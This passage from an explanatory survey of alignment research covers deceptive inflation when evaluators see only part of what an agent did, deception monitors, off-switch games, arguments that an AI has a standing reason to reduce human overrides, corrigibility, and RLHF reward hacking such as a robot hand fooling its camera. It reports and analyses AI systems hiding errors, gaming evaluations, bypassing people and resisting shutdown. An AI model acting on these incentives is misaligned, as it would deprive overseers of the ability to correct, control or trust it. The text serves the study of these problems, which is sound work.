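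Lang and colleagues define two errors to classify such failures. The overestimation error of a sequence is how far G_obs lies above the true return, and the underestimation error is how far it lies below. G_obs is 6 too high when the sloppy method fails and 4 too low when it succeeds, so the method's average overestimation error is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and its average underestimation error is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The careful method has neither error.

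A policy shows **deceptive inflation** relative to another if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs. It shows **overjustification** if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true value, so that it sacrifices too much true value to inform the evaluator. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week. Spending fifteen minutes on last week's work would leave time to plan the next steps. If the student spends the whole hour on it, the advisor is better informed but the student gets no direction.

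By the paper's Theorem 4.5, a policy that is optimal for J_obs but not truly optimal must show at least one of these, compared with a truly optimal policy that is not optimal for J_obs. The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals J_obs − J. Moving from the truly best policy to the best-looking one raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference grows, which can only happen if overestimation rises or underestimation falls. In the illustration, the difference grows from 0 to 4 because overestimation rises by 4.8 and underestimation rises by 0.8.

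Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the result as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true value. The sloppy method meets this condition because it gains 4 and loses 3.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive. An agent that pursues only J_obs will show it whenever hiding things raises J_obs. The theorem also doesn't show how often the best-looking policy is a bad one. Lang and colleagues construct one case in which the selected action looks better than it is but is still the best available, and another in which the selected action is better than it looks but is not the best. Finding that evaluators overrate a system therefore doesn't prove that a different system would have served them better.

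### Why suspicion is not always a remedy

Distrusting silence works only in some cases. In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that discards error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace. The evaluator dislikes this, and in the version with numbers a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks the agent either hid a failure or stopped after the drivers.

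If the installation works half the time, trying it openly is the best policy, worth 3.5, while trying it with errors hidden is worth 3. An evaluator who thinks that silence means a hidden failure half the time will value the policy of hiding errors at 4.5, so training selects it. If the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure above five in six, training selects the open policy.

Now suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1 and trying openly is worth −2.5, so the agent should stop. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure judges stopping at −4.4. The agent then does better by attempting an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. If the evaluator becomes less suspicious, the agent again does better by hiding errors. Whenever the chance of success is below one third but above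 zero, no level of suspicion makes training select the right policy. Hiding errors always looks better than stopping, because its failures leave the same log as stopping and it sometimes produces a visible success.

Sometimes no feedback the evaluator could give would lead training to favor the better behavior. Suppose a thorough repair is the better choice but occasionally ends in a visible error, while a superficial repair always looks finished. The evaluator can't tell the finished results apart, so any preference they express applies to both. If they prefer finished results to errors, the superficial repair scores higher because it never ends in an error, and if they prefer errors, training selects for errors.

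The argument depends heavily on the evaluator's beliefs staying the same while the agent's policy changes. In the illustration, the evaluator reads silence as a 60% chance of success whatever the agent does. But if the agent always uses the sloppy method, silence means success only 20% of the time, and an evaluator who knew that would judge the method at −3, its true value. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J whenever the evaluator knows the policy and the environment exactly and reasons perfectly. They call this case unrealistic, and such an evaluator would not need to look at any results.

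Real evaluators are probably somewhere in between. They can adjust their beliefs about silent logs only if they later find out what lay behind a sample of them. A few complete audits may therefore be more useful than many further reviews of the same partial log. Evaluators commonly see only part of the results. Lang and colleagues mention ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages it draws on, and later experiments have found that approval rose while correctness did not.

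People may also have to judge before they know how things will turn out. *RLHS* (2025) extends Lang and colleagues' concern to uncertainty about the future. It proposes collecting feedback in hindsight, on the grounds that people's judgement is harder to influence once they have experienced the outcomes.

### What feedback reveals if the evaluator's beliefs are known

Ordinary RLHF fails here partly because it ignores what the evaluator could see. Suppose the developers know that the evaluator takes silence to mean a 60% chance of success. From the judgement of +1, they can then infer that 0.6x + 0.4y = 1, where x is the worth of a silent success and y that of a silent failure. The true values x = 5 and y = −5 fit this equation, but so do x = −5 and y = 10, which would reward silent failures. More comparisons won't help, because they all depend on the same sum. The developers need other knowledge,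 such as that a success is worth the same whether or not anyone logs it. They could then learn from visible successes that x is 5, so y must be −5.

Lang and colleagues prove in general (Theorem 5.2) that when the developers know the evaluator's beliefs, feedback determines the returns up to a constant and an "ambiguity". The ambiguity is the set of all changes to the returns that some reward function could produce and that average out to zero under every belief the evaluator may form. If the only such change is zero, feedback identifies the best policy just as it does under full observation.

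The tests of this used a simulated evaluator and two small tasks. One is the CUDA installation. In the other, the agent has installed Python and can then install NumPy, a mathematics library. A quiet installation logs only errors, so an empty log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent skipped it. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the evaluator would rather not read it.

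| Task | Chance of success | How the evaluator reads silence | Truly best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Install openly | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% quiet success | Install quietly | Skip | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% quiet success | Install quietly | Install with long log | Install quietly |

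Modelling the beliefs led to the best policy in three of the four cases, and ordinary RLHF did so in none. Both CUDA cases leave some ambiguity, however, which makes this result somewhat less encouraging. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback determines only an average for the two possibilities. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second case to luck. They also give an example in which some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would.

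The developers will not know anyone's beliefs exactly. Theorem 5.4 shows that, if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns. How small the error in beliefs must be depends on the case. In the illustration with x known to be 5, assuming 55% instead of 60% changes the inferred worth of a silent failure from −5 to −3.9. If the evaluator is 95% sure that silence means success and the developers assume 90%, they infer that a silent failure is worth 0 instead of −5, as if it did no harm.

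Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest that people think in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a vulnerability. This is more realistic than supposing that people assign probabilities to complete sequences of events. In their model, an evaluator's rating is the sum of the features they believe are present, each weighted by how much they like it. Developers who know these beliefs can calculate the weights from the ratings, and four ratings can be enough for four features.

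This also covers an evaluator who sees everything but doesn't understand it. In one example, an evaluator rates four blocks of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because they notice no vulnerabilities in any block, their ratings are compatible with any attitude to vulnerabilities, including liking them. Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, whose vulnerability the evaluator notices. With this block included, the ratings determine all the weights correctly, even though the evaluator still misjudges the other block. But the developers have to know which vulnerability the evaluator missed. If they assumed that the evaluator had noticed both, they would find the ratings contradictory or infer the wrong weights.

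Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true model can and leaves no ambiguity, which reduces what developers have to know. These requirements work against each other because a model with more features is more likely to include those the evaluator uses, but needs more varied feedback to settle all the weights. The substitute's ambiguity is also never smaller than the true model's. They propose taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model, but did not test this.

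### Giving a monitor the full record

Li and colleagues object that modeling an evaluator's beliefs requires someone to specify those beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for open-ended tasks. They leave the evaluator's partial view as it is and add a monitor, a second AI model that reads the full record of what the agent did and reports any deception. A verifier checks each report. The monitor receives a reward of c for a correct accusation, −c for a false one, and 0 for correctly reporting that there was no deception. The agent loses λ times the monitor's reward.

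With a perfect verifier, the agent does best by being honest if λ is large enough and some truly optimal policy is honest. In the illustration, if c is 1 and the monitor catches every silent failure, the sloppy method scores 1 − 0.8λ, which is below the careful method's 0 when λ exceeds 1.25. Li and colleagues' condition is stricter than necessary. It requires the average penalty to exceed the whole gain from evaluation error, so λ must be above 5.

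With an imperfect verifier, the result still holds if the error in the verifier's average score is always less than c/2 and the penalties remain large enough. The limit on error is demanding because it applies to every possible record and report. If the verifier usually fails to recognise even one kind of deception, the guarantee no longer holds, and training gives the agent an incentive to find that kind. Shah and colleagues' advice to keep a monitor out of training addresses this risk. Li and colleagues train the agent on the monitor's reports, but they also keep training the monitor, faster than the agent, so that it can adapt to new kinds of deception.

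They tried the method on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and report that it mitigated deception 26% better than the strongest alternative in a role-playing task. The gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. This is evidence that the approach can work when the record shows what happened and the verifier can understand it. The theorem does not help an evaluator who lacks the knowledge to judge a complete record, because it assumes that the verifier has that knowledge.

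### Judgements that are wrong in a consistent way

Training may misinterpret feedback even from someone who sees and understands everything. For example, people often value a state for what it leads to, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines what happens if a reward model treats such judgements as being about the state itself.

In a numerical version of the paper's example, an agent waits in a neutral state and can try to leave, which works one time in ten. Leaving takes it to an unpleasant state worth −1, from which it can go straight to a state worth 10 before starting again. The best policy repeats this cycle and earns an average of 0.75 per step. A person who takes the future into account will rate the unpleasant state 7.5 above the neutral one, because it is closer to the reward. If the reward model learns this rating as the reward for being there, the agent's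 best plan is to stay in the unpleasant state forever and earn −1 per step. The paper proves that this happens whenever the final reward is above a threshold, which is about 1.1 here. The result depends on the person counting future prospects in the comparison, whereas the standard guarantee assumes that they compare only what happens within each sequence.

Evaluators may also misjudge one particular kind of case. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, describes this with three quantities:

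- α is the fraction of cases in which the feedback is biased.
- ε is the size of the bias, measured as the distance between 50% and the evaluator's chance of picking the better answer.
- γ is the average loss from using the wrong policy in those cases.

There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which answers are better in the biased cases. The developer has n labels to work out which world is the real one. By Theorem 1, the expected loss in at least one of the worlds is no less than

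(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), with κ = 4ε · artanh(2ε).

The number κ measures how much a label from a biased case can reveal. If 1% of cases are biased and ε is 0.1, κ is about 0.08. The loss is then at least 11% of γ after 1,000 labels, but this lower bound falls below 0.01% of γ after 10,000. The theorem does not rule out that the gap closes as labels accumulate, although the paper's subtitle is *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

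Theorem 2 shows that the barrier disappears if the developer can tell which cases are biased. The developer can then ignore the other cases, which carry no information about the question, and take a majority vote among the labels from the biased ones. About 230 such labels are enough to bring the expected loss down to 1% of γ, although finding them means looking through about 23,000 cases.

However, the paper's definition of the bias contradicts an assumption in its proofs. Under the definition, with an ε of 0.1, the evaluator picks the better answer 60% of the time in one world and 40% of the time in the other. But the better answer also differs between the worlds. If it is A in the first and B in the second, the evaluator picks A 60% of the time in both, so no number of labels can distinguish the worlds, even if we know which cases are biased. The proofs assume that the labels do differ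 between the worlds. Read literally, the definition makes the situation worse than Theorem 1 suggests, and Theorem 2 fails.

A developer who also knows the direction of the bias can correct for it. Developers sometimes know this, for example when they find that raters favour answers that match the raters' own views. If they know only where the feedback is unreliable, they can still get trustworthy judgements of a few of those cases from experts. Biases that nobody has noticed are the hardest to deal with.

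### Feedback that carries too little information

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the evaluator as a communication channel of limited capacity. What a person wants shapes an internal judgement, which shapes the feedback they give, and each step lets through only so much information. Suppose there are M equally likely things the person might want, and an action that suits one of them fails completely for the others. If the feedback carries at most C bits, then the chance of failure is at least

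1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M.

With 1,024 possibilities, log₂ M is 10. If the feedback carries 3 bits, the failure rate is at least 60%, however good the learning algorithm is. This lower bound falls to zero only if the feedback carries at least 9 bits.

Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot overcome this limit. That is true only because each piece of feedback in the model is about a new target. If an evaluator gave four independent 3-bit answers about the same target, they could convey up to 12 bits, and the bound would disappear. The model therefore fits one-off requests better than lasting values. A user who types one short instruction may well leave too many possibilities open. When thousands of comparisons concern the same wish for honest answers, the information can add up, although a bias shared by all the comparisons will remain. People can also increase their capacity by taking more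 time or using tools.

An evaluation can also cover only a limited number of qualities. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue from five axioms that some distortion is inevitable. The first four are that work has N different qualities, with N at least 2, that the evaluation reduces them to a smaller number K, that the agent responds to the evaluation, and that the agent has limited effort to divide among the qualities. The fifth, needed only for agents with tools, is that N grows at least in proportion to the square of the number of tools, because tools can interact in pairs.

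They derive from the first four axioms that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than people would want. The derivation also assumes that a fraction λ of the agent's motivation comes from the evaluation and the rest from what people actually want. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation measures only one of them, and λ is one half. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent spends 80% of its effort on the measured quality instead of the ideal 50%. The total value of its work is then about 5% below the best possible, so distortion can be small even if it is inevitable. With λ at 0.9, the agent spends 99% of its effort on the measured quality, and the loss is about 23%. In the model of an incomplete proxy, where the machine optimizes only the proxy, λ is in effect 1.

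This conclusion depends on the assumption that some qualities have no effect on the score, which does not follow from the axiom that evaluation is finite. In Wang and Huang's model, what people want is a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluation that reported exactly this number would satisfy the axiom, with K equal to 1, and an agent that maximised it would divide its effort perfectly. The assumption is realistic for a security flaw that no reviewer or test would detect, but less so for an overall rating from an attentive person, which can reflect qualities that nobody listed.

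Wang and Huang also find that tools make the problem worse. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools give 55 qualities to check and 100 tools give 5,050. An organisation that runs five checks per tool covers 91% of them in the first case and 10% in the second. Coverage falls towards zero as long as the number of checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This calculation assumes that every interaction needs its own check, but running a finished program can reveal faults in many interactions at once. It also assumes that a fixed share of all pairs interact. If each tool works with only a handful of others, the number of interactions grows in proportion to the number of tools, and coverage doesn't have to fall.

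## Arguments about whether a system will accept correction

The remedies so far, from replacing a proxy to auditing a complete log, assume that the system continues to accept correction and that reviews are frequent enough to keep up with the changes it makes. But a system may have an incentive to resist correction. A robot sent to fetch coffee can't deliver it if someone switches the robot off on the way. A robot that pursues this goal competently therefore does better if nobody can reach the switch, even if its designers never gave it the goal of surviving. Researchers have used small games to work out when this incentive arises and what would remove it.

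### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that aims at whatever is good for a particular person, without knowing exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind and three options:

- act at once, which bypasses the person
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the plan and wait, after which the person either allows the action or switches the robot off

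Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, waiting yields 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad case, which averages 6. By Theorem 1, waiting for such a person is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot's estimates are, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

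This works only because the person's decision depends on whether the action is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth 1, and the robot would do better without the switch. The theorem also assumes that the robot already aims at the person's good. The game does not address how training could produce such a robot, which is the inner alignment problem.

People also misjudge things, and studies of human approvers have measured how often. If the person is right with probability p, waiting yields 6p in the good case and loses 4(1 − p) in the bad one, so its expected value is 10p − 4. This beats acting only if p exceeds 0.6. Waiting yields 5 with a judge who is right 90% of the time, but only 1.5 with one who is right 55% of the time.

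When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting should wait for a person only if that person is right more often than the robot would be alone, so the threshold is the robot's own confidence that the action is good. If the robot is 95% sure, the person must be right more than 95% of the time. A larger possible loss lowers the threshold. If the bad outcome were worth −100, the same robot should wait for someone who was right 66% of the time.

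A robot that is certain which action is right should let a person overrule it only if that person never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

They also give a formula for the advantage of waiting when the robot's estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance V:

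V·S − |μ|·C.

S is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the person judges perfectly and the robot's belief about the action's value has a mean of 2, the advantage of waiting is about 3.1 when the standard deviation is 10, but less than 0.01 when it is 1. The incentive to wait therefore almost disappears as the robot becomes more certain, and even rare human errors can then outweigh it.

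Designers could keep the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful, especially when it has many possible actions. Learning can reduce the robot's uncertainty. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a robot that learns a person's taste from comparisons, such as between risottos with different amounts of butter. The person sometimes picks the worse of two similar options. In their model, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. The comparisons that improve a reward model can therefore also weaken the robot's reason to defer.

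### Listening without deferring

Very few human errors may be enough to remove an assistant's incentive to ask before acting. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. It estimates that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better not to ask.

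That figure comes from a case in which the assistant is already 90% sure and has little to lose. If the range were −40 to 60, asking would be worthwhile as long as fewer than 31% of answers were misleading. Neth argues that for any error rate, one can construct a case in which the assistant is so sure that asking is not worthwhile.

Misleading answers may come from a noisy connection, self-deception or strategy. Benavoli and colleagues find that the person in their model has no incentive to lie, but this addresses only strategic answers.

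The off-switch theorem resembles a classic result that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation. Neth points out that deferring means both receiving information and giving up the option to act after a refusal. If Alice's answers are misleading 2% of the time, the assistant loses nothing by listening to her, but it will book the hotel whatever she says.

The classic result also has exceptions. A system whose decision rule gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. A system that might process new information incorrectly can have reason to refuse it. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems can at best approximate it.

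Neth accepts that a system can reasonably ignore people when they are probably wrong, if its initial beliefs about people are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because developers would not have to specify what people want. If deference depends on the system's initial beliefs about what people want, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth gives no figure for how often real systems would fail to defer, but considers the probability substantial because people seem to send misleading signals about their preferences all the time.

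### When the system's model of the person is wrong

A system can be uncertain about what a person wants and still leave out the possibility that matters. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows this with an example of a programming error. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on a preference that only the person knows. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error that makes the system calculate the −50 as +54.

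The faulty system is uncertain whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but either is better than 1. Nothing the person says about their preference can therefore change its choice, so it has no reason to obey an instruction to shut down. The error coincides with the harmful preference 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. All other cases together can add at most 1.9, so people would be better off without the system.

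This doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which guarantees a positive incentive to wait only if the system thinks the action might be bad. But people most need a shutdown button when other safeguards have failed, and Carey objects to a button that works only if the rest of the system is free of critical errors. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the person can get an average of 0.9 in the example. Hard-coding fails if the system can avoid situations where the button works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, within a system that has no incentive to remove it and some incentive to keep it.

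*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a system that learns what people value will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. Two of these conditions are hard to meet in practice. The person must never request a shutdown when none is needed, and the system must know what the person has observed.

### When the system knows something the person does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) allows the system to have private information. In one example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. The four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

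| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2 on average, which yields 1 overall. The best arrangement is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, which yields 1.75. The gain comes from running legacy code on version 1.0, which the person would have refused in case the code was modern. The assistant therefore acts without asking half the time, even though the two share a goal and reason perfectly.

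If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, the person can approve exactly the two good combinations. Always asking then yields 2, and bypassing the person gains nothing. Garber and colleagues prove that no policy does better than always asking whenever the system can communicate everything it has observed or the person already knows it.

Partial improvements in what the person can see or what the system can tell them can make the system defer less. In a variant with three versions, when the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When the person sees the whole number, the best arrangement is for the assistant to run one type of code without asking. Letting the system send one more message can also change it from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

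In these examples, the system bypasses the person for their benefit. But a person who notices the bypass cannot tell from this alone whether the system used private knowledge well or pursued the wrong goal. People who want to treat every bypass as a warning sign may have to accept somewhat worse results, such as 1 instead of 1.75.

### A standing reason to reduce overrides

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a capable system that regards its goal as settled, meaning that it sees no value in being overridden because it doesn't expect people's interventions to tell it anything useful or catch its mistakes. The possibility of an override therefore only reduces how much of its goal the system can expect to achieve. If v is the probability of an override and L is the expected loss from one, that reduction is vL.

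Suppose a system would achieve 100 units of its goal without interference, and there is a 5% chance of an override that would reduce this by 60 units. The expected loss is 3 units, and lowering the chance to 2% would cut that loss by 1.8. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that takes time and that an override would set back, which is why Clark says that a revocable goal gives the system a standing reason to reduce overrides.

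Whether the system acts on this reason depends on what it stands to lose. If an attempt to reduce overrides had a 10% chance of provoking an override, that risk alone would lose the system 5.7 in the example, while it could gain at most 3, so it would do better to comply. Clark acknowledges that the argument establishes an incentive but does not predict behaviour. The argument also doesn't apply to systems without a complete ranking of outcomes, and some proposals for safe shutdown aim to build such systems.

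A system that values human welfare may still have an incentive to resist correction. It has a strong reason not to harm humanity, but not necessarily a reason to preserve people's power to overrule it. Usually only a few people hold this power. If the system's goal adds up the welfare of a million people and ten of them can override the system, a loss that affects only those ten barely changes the total. The argument fails if the goal forbids the system from ever violating people's informed control, or counts losing that control as a harm to everyone the system affects.

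A low rate of overrides is hard to interpret. Overrides may become rare because people can see what a system does and have good reason to trust it, or because the system has made its behaviour harder to see. Clark calls the first trust and the second capture, and argues that compliant behaviour alone cannot show which has occurred.

The argument is compatible with the off-switch game, because a system that expects people to catch its errors has a reason to preserve their ability to do so. It can have this reason even if it is certain about its goal, as long as it thinks it might make mistakes in pursuing it. There is disagreement about how many systems regard their goals as settled, and Clark notes that nobody has tested whether they also regard their competence as settled. Neth raises a more basic doubt about all these models, which is that nothing in the design of current AI systems obviously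 corresponds to the models' decision rules.

### Corrigibility

Developers could try to build deference in directly instead of relying on uncertainty to produce it. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. Such a system must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and ensure that any new systems it creates are corrigible too.

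As a small test case, they consider a system with a shutdown button and set five requirements for its goal:

- The system shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent this.
- It has no incentive to cause it.
- Any systems it builds also obey the button.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Penalizing a system for deceiving people or blocking its shutdown button leaves the underlying incentive in place. The system would still gain by influencing people in ways that the programmers' definition of deception didn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

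Another approach is to reward the system for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the system, shutdown is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone yields 7. If the system can reduce the chance to 10% by an action that lowers the value of normal operation to 9, interfering yields 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5. If shutdown is worth 20, the system gains by making people more likely to press the button. It has no reason to interfere if shutdown is also worth 10, but the value of normal operation changes as the system runs, so the reward would have to change with it.

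Utility indifference makes a system value shutting down and continuing to run equally by continually adjusting its reward for shutdown. Soares and colleagues show that this has at least two flaws. Because the adjustment makes up for anything the system loses in a shutdown, the system has no reason to give up anything, however small, to ensure that the systems it builds also shut down when the button is pressed. It also chooses its actions as if nobody will ever press the button, which distorts how it treats bad news.

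Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the system if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss without interfering is worth 5. If the system arranges for tails to trigger the shutdown button, then an unpressed button implies heads, which the system values at 10. Indifference gives the shutdown case the same value. The arrangement therefore appears to be worth 10, although it does not make heads more likely.

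Later work suggests that these difficulties extend beyond the proposals that failed in 2015. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proves three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so requires a sacrifice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that maximising a single reward added up over time cannot satisfy all five requirements in every setting of a certain class. This class includes settings where the agent earns no reward after shutdown and can take another action that permanently replaces its reward with a higher one.

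The same paper proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for violating a safety objective. This avoids having to find the right reward for shutdown. The result only covers which objectives to specify, so developers would need further evidence that a trained system had acquired them in that order.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown an AI system's goal. If such a system escaped human control, it would shut itself down instead of causing harm. The main objection, which goes back to Soares and colleagues, is that the system would have an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off, possibly by behaving badly. The paper argues that this problem is less serious than it looks.

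### Outside correction or built-in motives

Corrigibility is also a built-in motive, but it is meant to support correction from outside. Some researchers want systems to have motives that would make much of that correction unnecessary. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that people will be unable to give good enough feedback to systems much more intelligent than themselves. A system that has only learned to satisfy its supervisors may also fail in situations they did not foresee, because it doesn't understand the reasons behind their judgements. The researchers propose giving AI systems self-awareness, self-reflection and empathy, so that the systems infer what people need and prioritise it of their own accord. Their model is human morality, which they trace to mammals' care for their young.

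Zeng and colleagues want to keep outside oversight and leave the final decision to people. They note that a system skilled at understanding what people think and intend can use that skill to help or deceive them. In their framework, people and AI systems also shape their shared values together. This might correct human mistakes, but it would make oversight less independent, since the system would help set the standard people use to judge it.

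In *Alignment as Institutional Design*, Chai (2026) compares outside correction to keeping order in a city only by having police watch everyone. Chai argues that training on feedback changes a system's outputs but leaves its internal organisation unconstrained, and that people can check only a small share of what an agent does over thousands of steps. Such training also treats conflicts between values, such as honesty and kindness, as if averaging people's preferences could settle them. Chai would instead divide the system into modules that compete for computing resources, so that behaving well takes each module fewer resources than any other strategy.

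For example, if one module makes up an answer, another detects that it conflicts with stored facts. The modules responsible then lose resources, so they lose more by making things up than by working out the truth. This could catch some errors that no person would see. But it depends on the stored facts being correct and covering the question, so the internal penalties are proxies as well. Chai acknowledges that competition could settle into a stable but useless pattern, such as bland answers that never conflict with anything, and that designers still have to decide which values to build in. Chai calls human oversight "a permanent structural requirement", needed to design the structure, set its rules and watch for drift.

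Neither proposal claims that built-in motives can replace an outside check, but they disagree about how much to rely on each. The case for motives is strongest where people cannot review every action, because a system with good motives should behave well even when nobody is watching. But people still have to find out whether the system has those motives. Training for empathy could instead produce a system that only looks empathetic to its evaluators, just as training in mazes with red doors could produce a system that seeks red things.

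Even if developers succeed in instilling a motive, it may not be enough to make a system accept correction. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes up an idea from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and simulates a learner, the "child", under a supervisor, the "mother", who can interrupt its reward. The child has a built-in motive to care, but this did not protect the mother when the child also had an action that disabled her. The paper calculates that the child leaves her running only if the reward for care is at least about 82% of the reward the child earns for itself, so a motive of fixed strength becomes too weak as the child's own reward grows.

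The kind of intervention made a large difference. At one level of the child's own reward, the child frequently switched the mother off in every run of the "stop" conditions, but almost never did so in the "correction" conditions. The simulated world is tiny and its results may not carry over to large models, but they show why a check for good motives has to include how strong those motives are relative to everything else the system is rewarded for.

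Human oversight of a system's goals has to come early enough for people to act on what they find. Soares and colleagues observed in 2015 that engineers could correct the systems of the time by stopping and changing them. While this is still possible, people who find bad motives in a system can correct it. Once they need the system's cooperation to stop it, they can correct it only if the motives they are checking are already good enough for it to cooperate.

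## Experiments on training systems for human approval

Developers make many changes to AI systems by training them on human judgements. Experiments show what this training does with a limited number of judgements and a real learning algorithm, whereas the proofs often assume unlimited feedback and ideal training.

### Teaching what people can recognise but not specify

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues first tried RLHF on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, RLHF with 700 comparisons of clips by a person nearly matched training on the score. They also tried replacing the person with a program that always chose the clip with the higher score. With 1,400 of the program's choices, RLHF did slightly better than training on the score, perhaps because the reward model also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high score.

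Seven Atari games needed more feedback (5,500 comparisons per game), and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the system did better than one that learned from the game's own score. In Qbert, the system never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The method is most useful for tasks that have no score. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and another robot learned to run on one leg from 800. In the racing game Enduro, a car learned to stay level with the others instead of passing them from about 1,300. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand. It worked, but the flip was less elegant than the one learned from less than an hour of feedback.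 The researchers gave the feedback for these new behaviours themselves and judged success by watching, so the results show little more than that the robots and the car did what the researchers wanted.

Two failures from the same project had different causes. One came from the reward model, which captured only part of what mattered when the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. Collecting new comparisons during training helped.

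In the other case, the evaluator was at fault. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, that the evaluators saw the scene from a single angle. More comparisons from that angle would have rewarded the trick further. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. This fix was possible because somebody had noticed the trick and knew what the evaluators were missing.

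### How far to push a reward model

Measuring how the quality of a chatbot's answers changes during training is harder than seeing that a Pong player isn't scoring, because it takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

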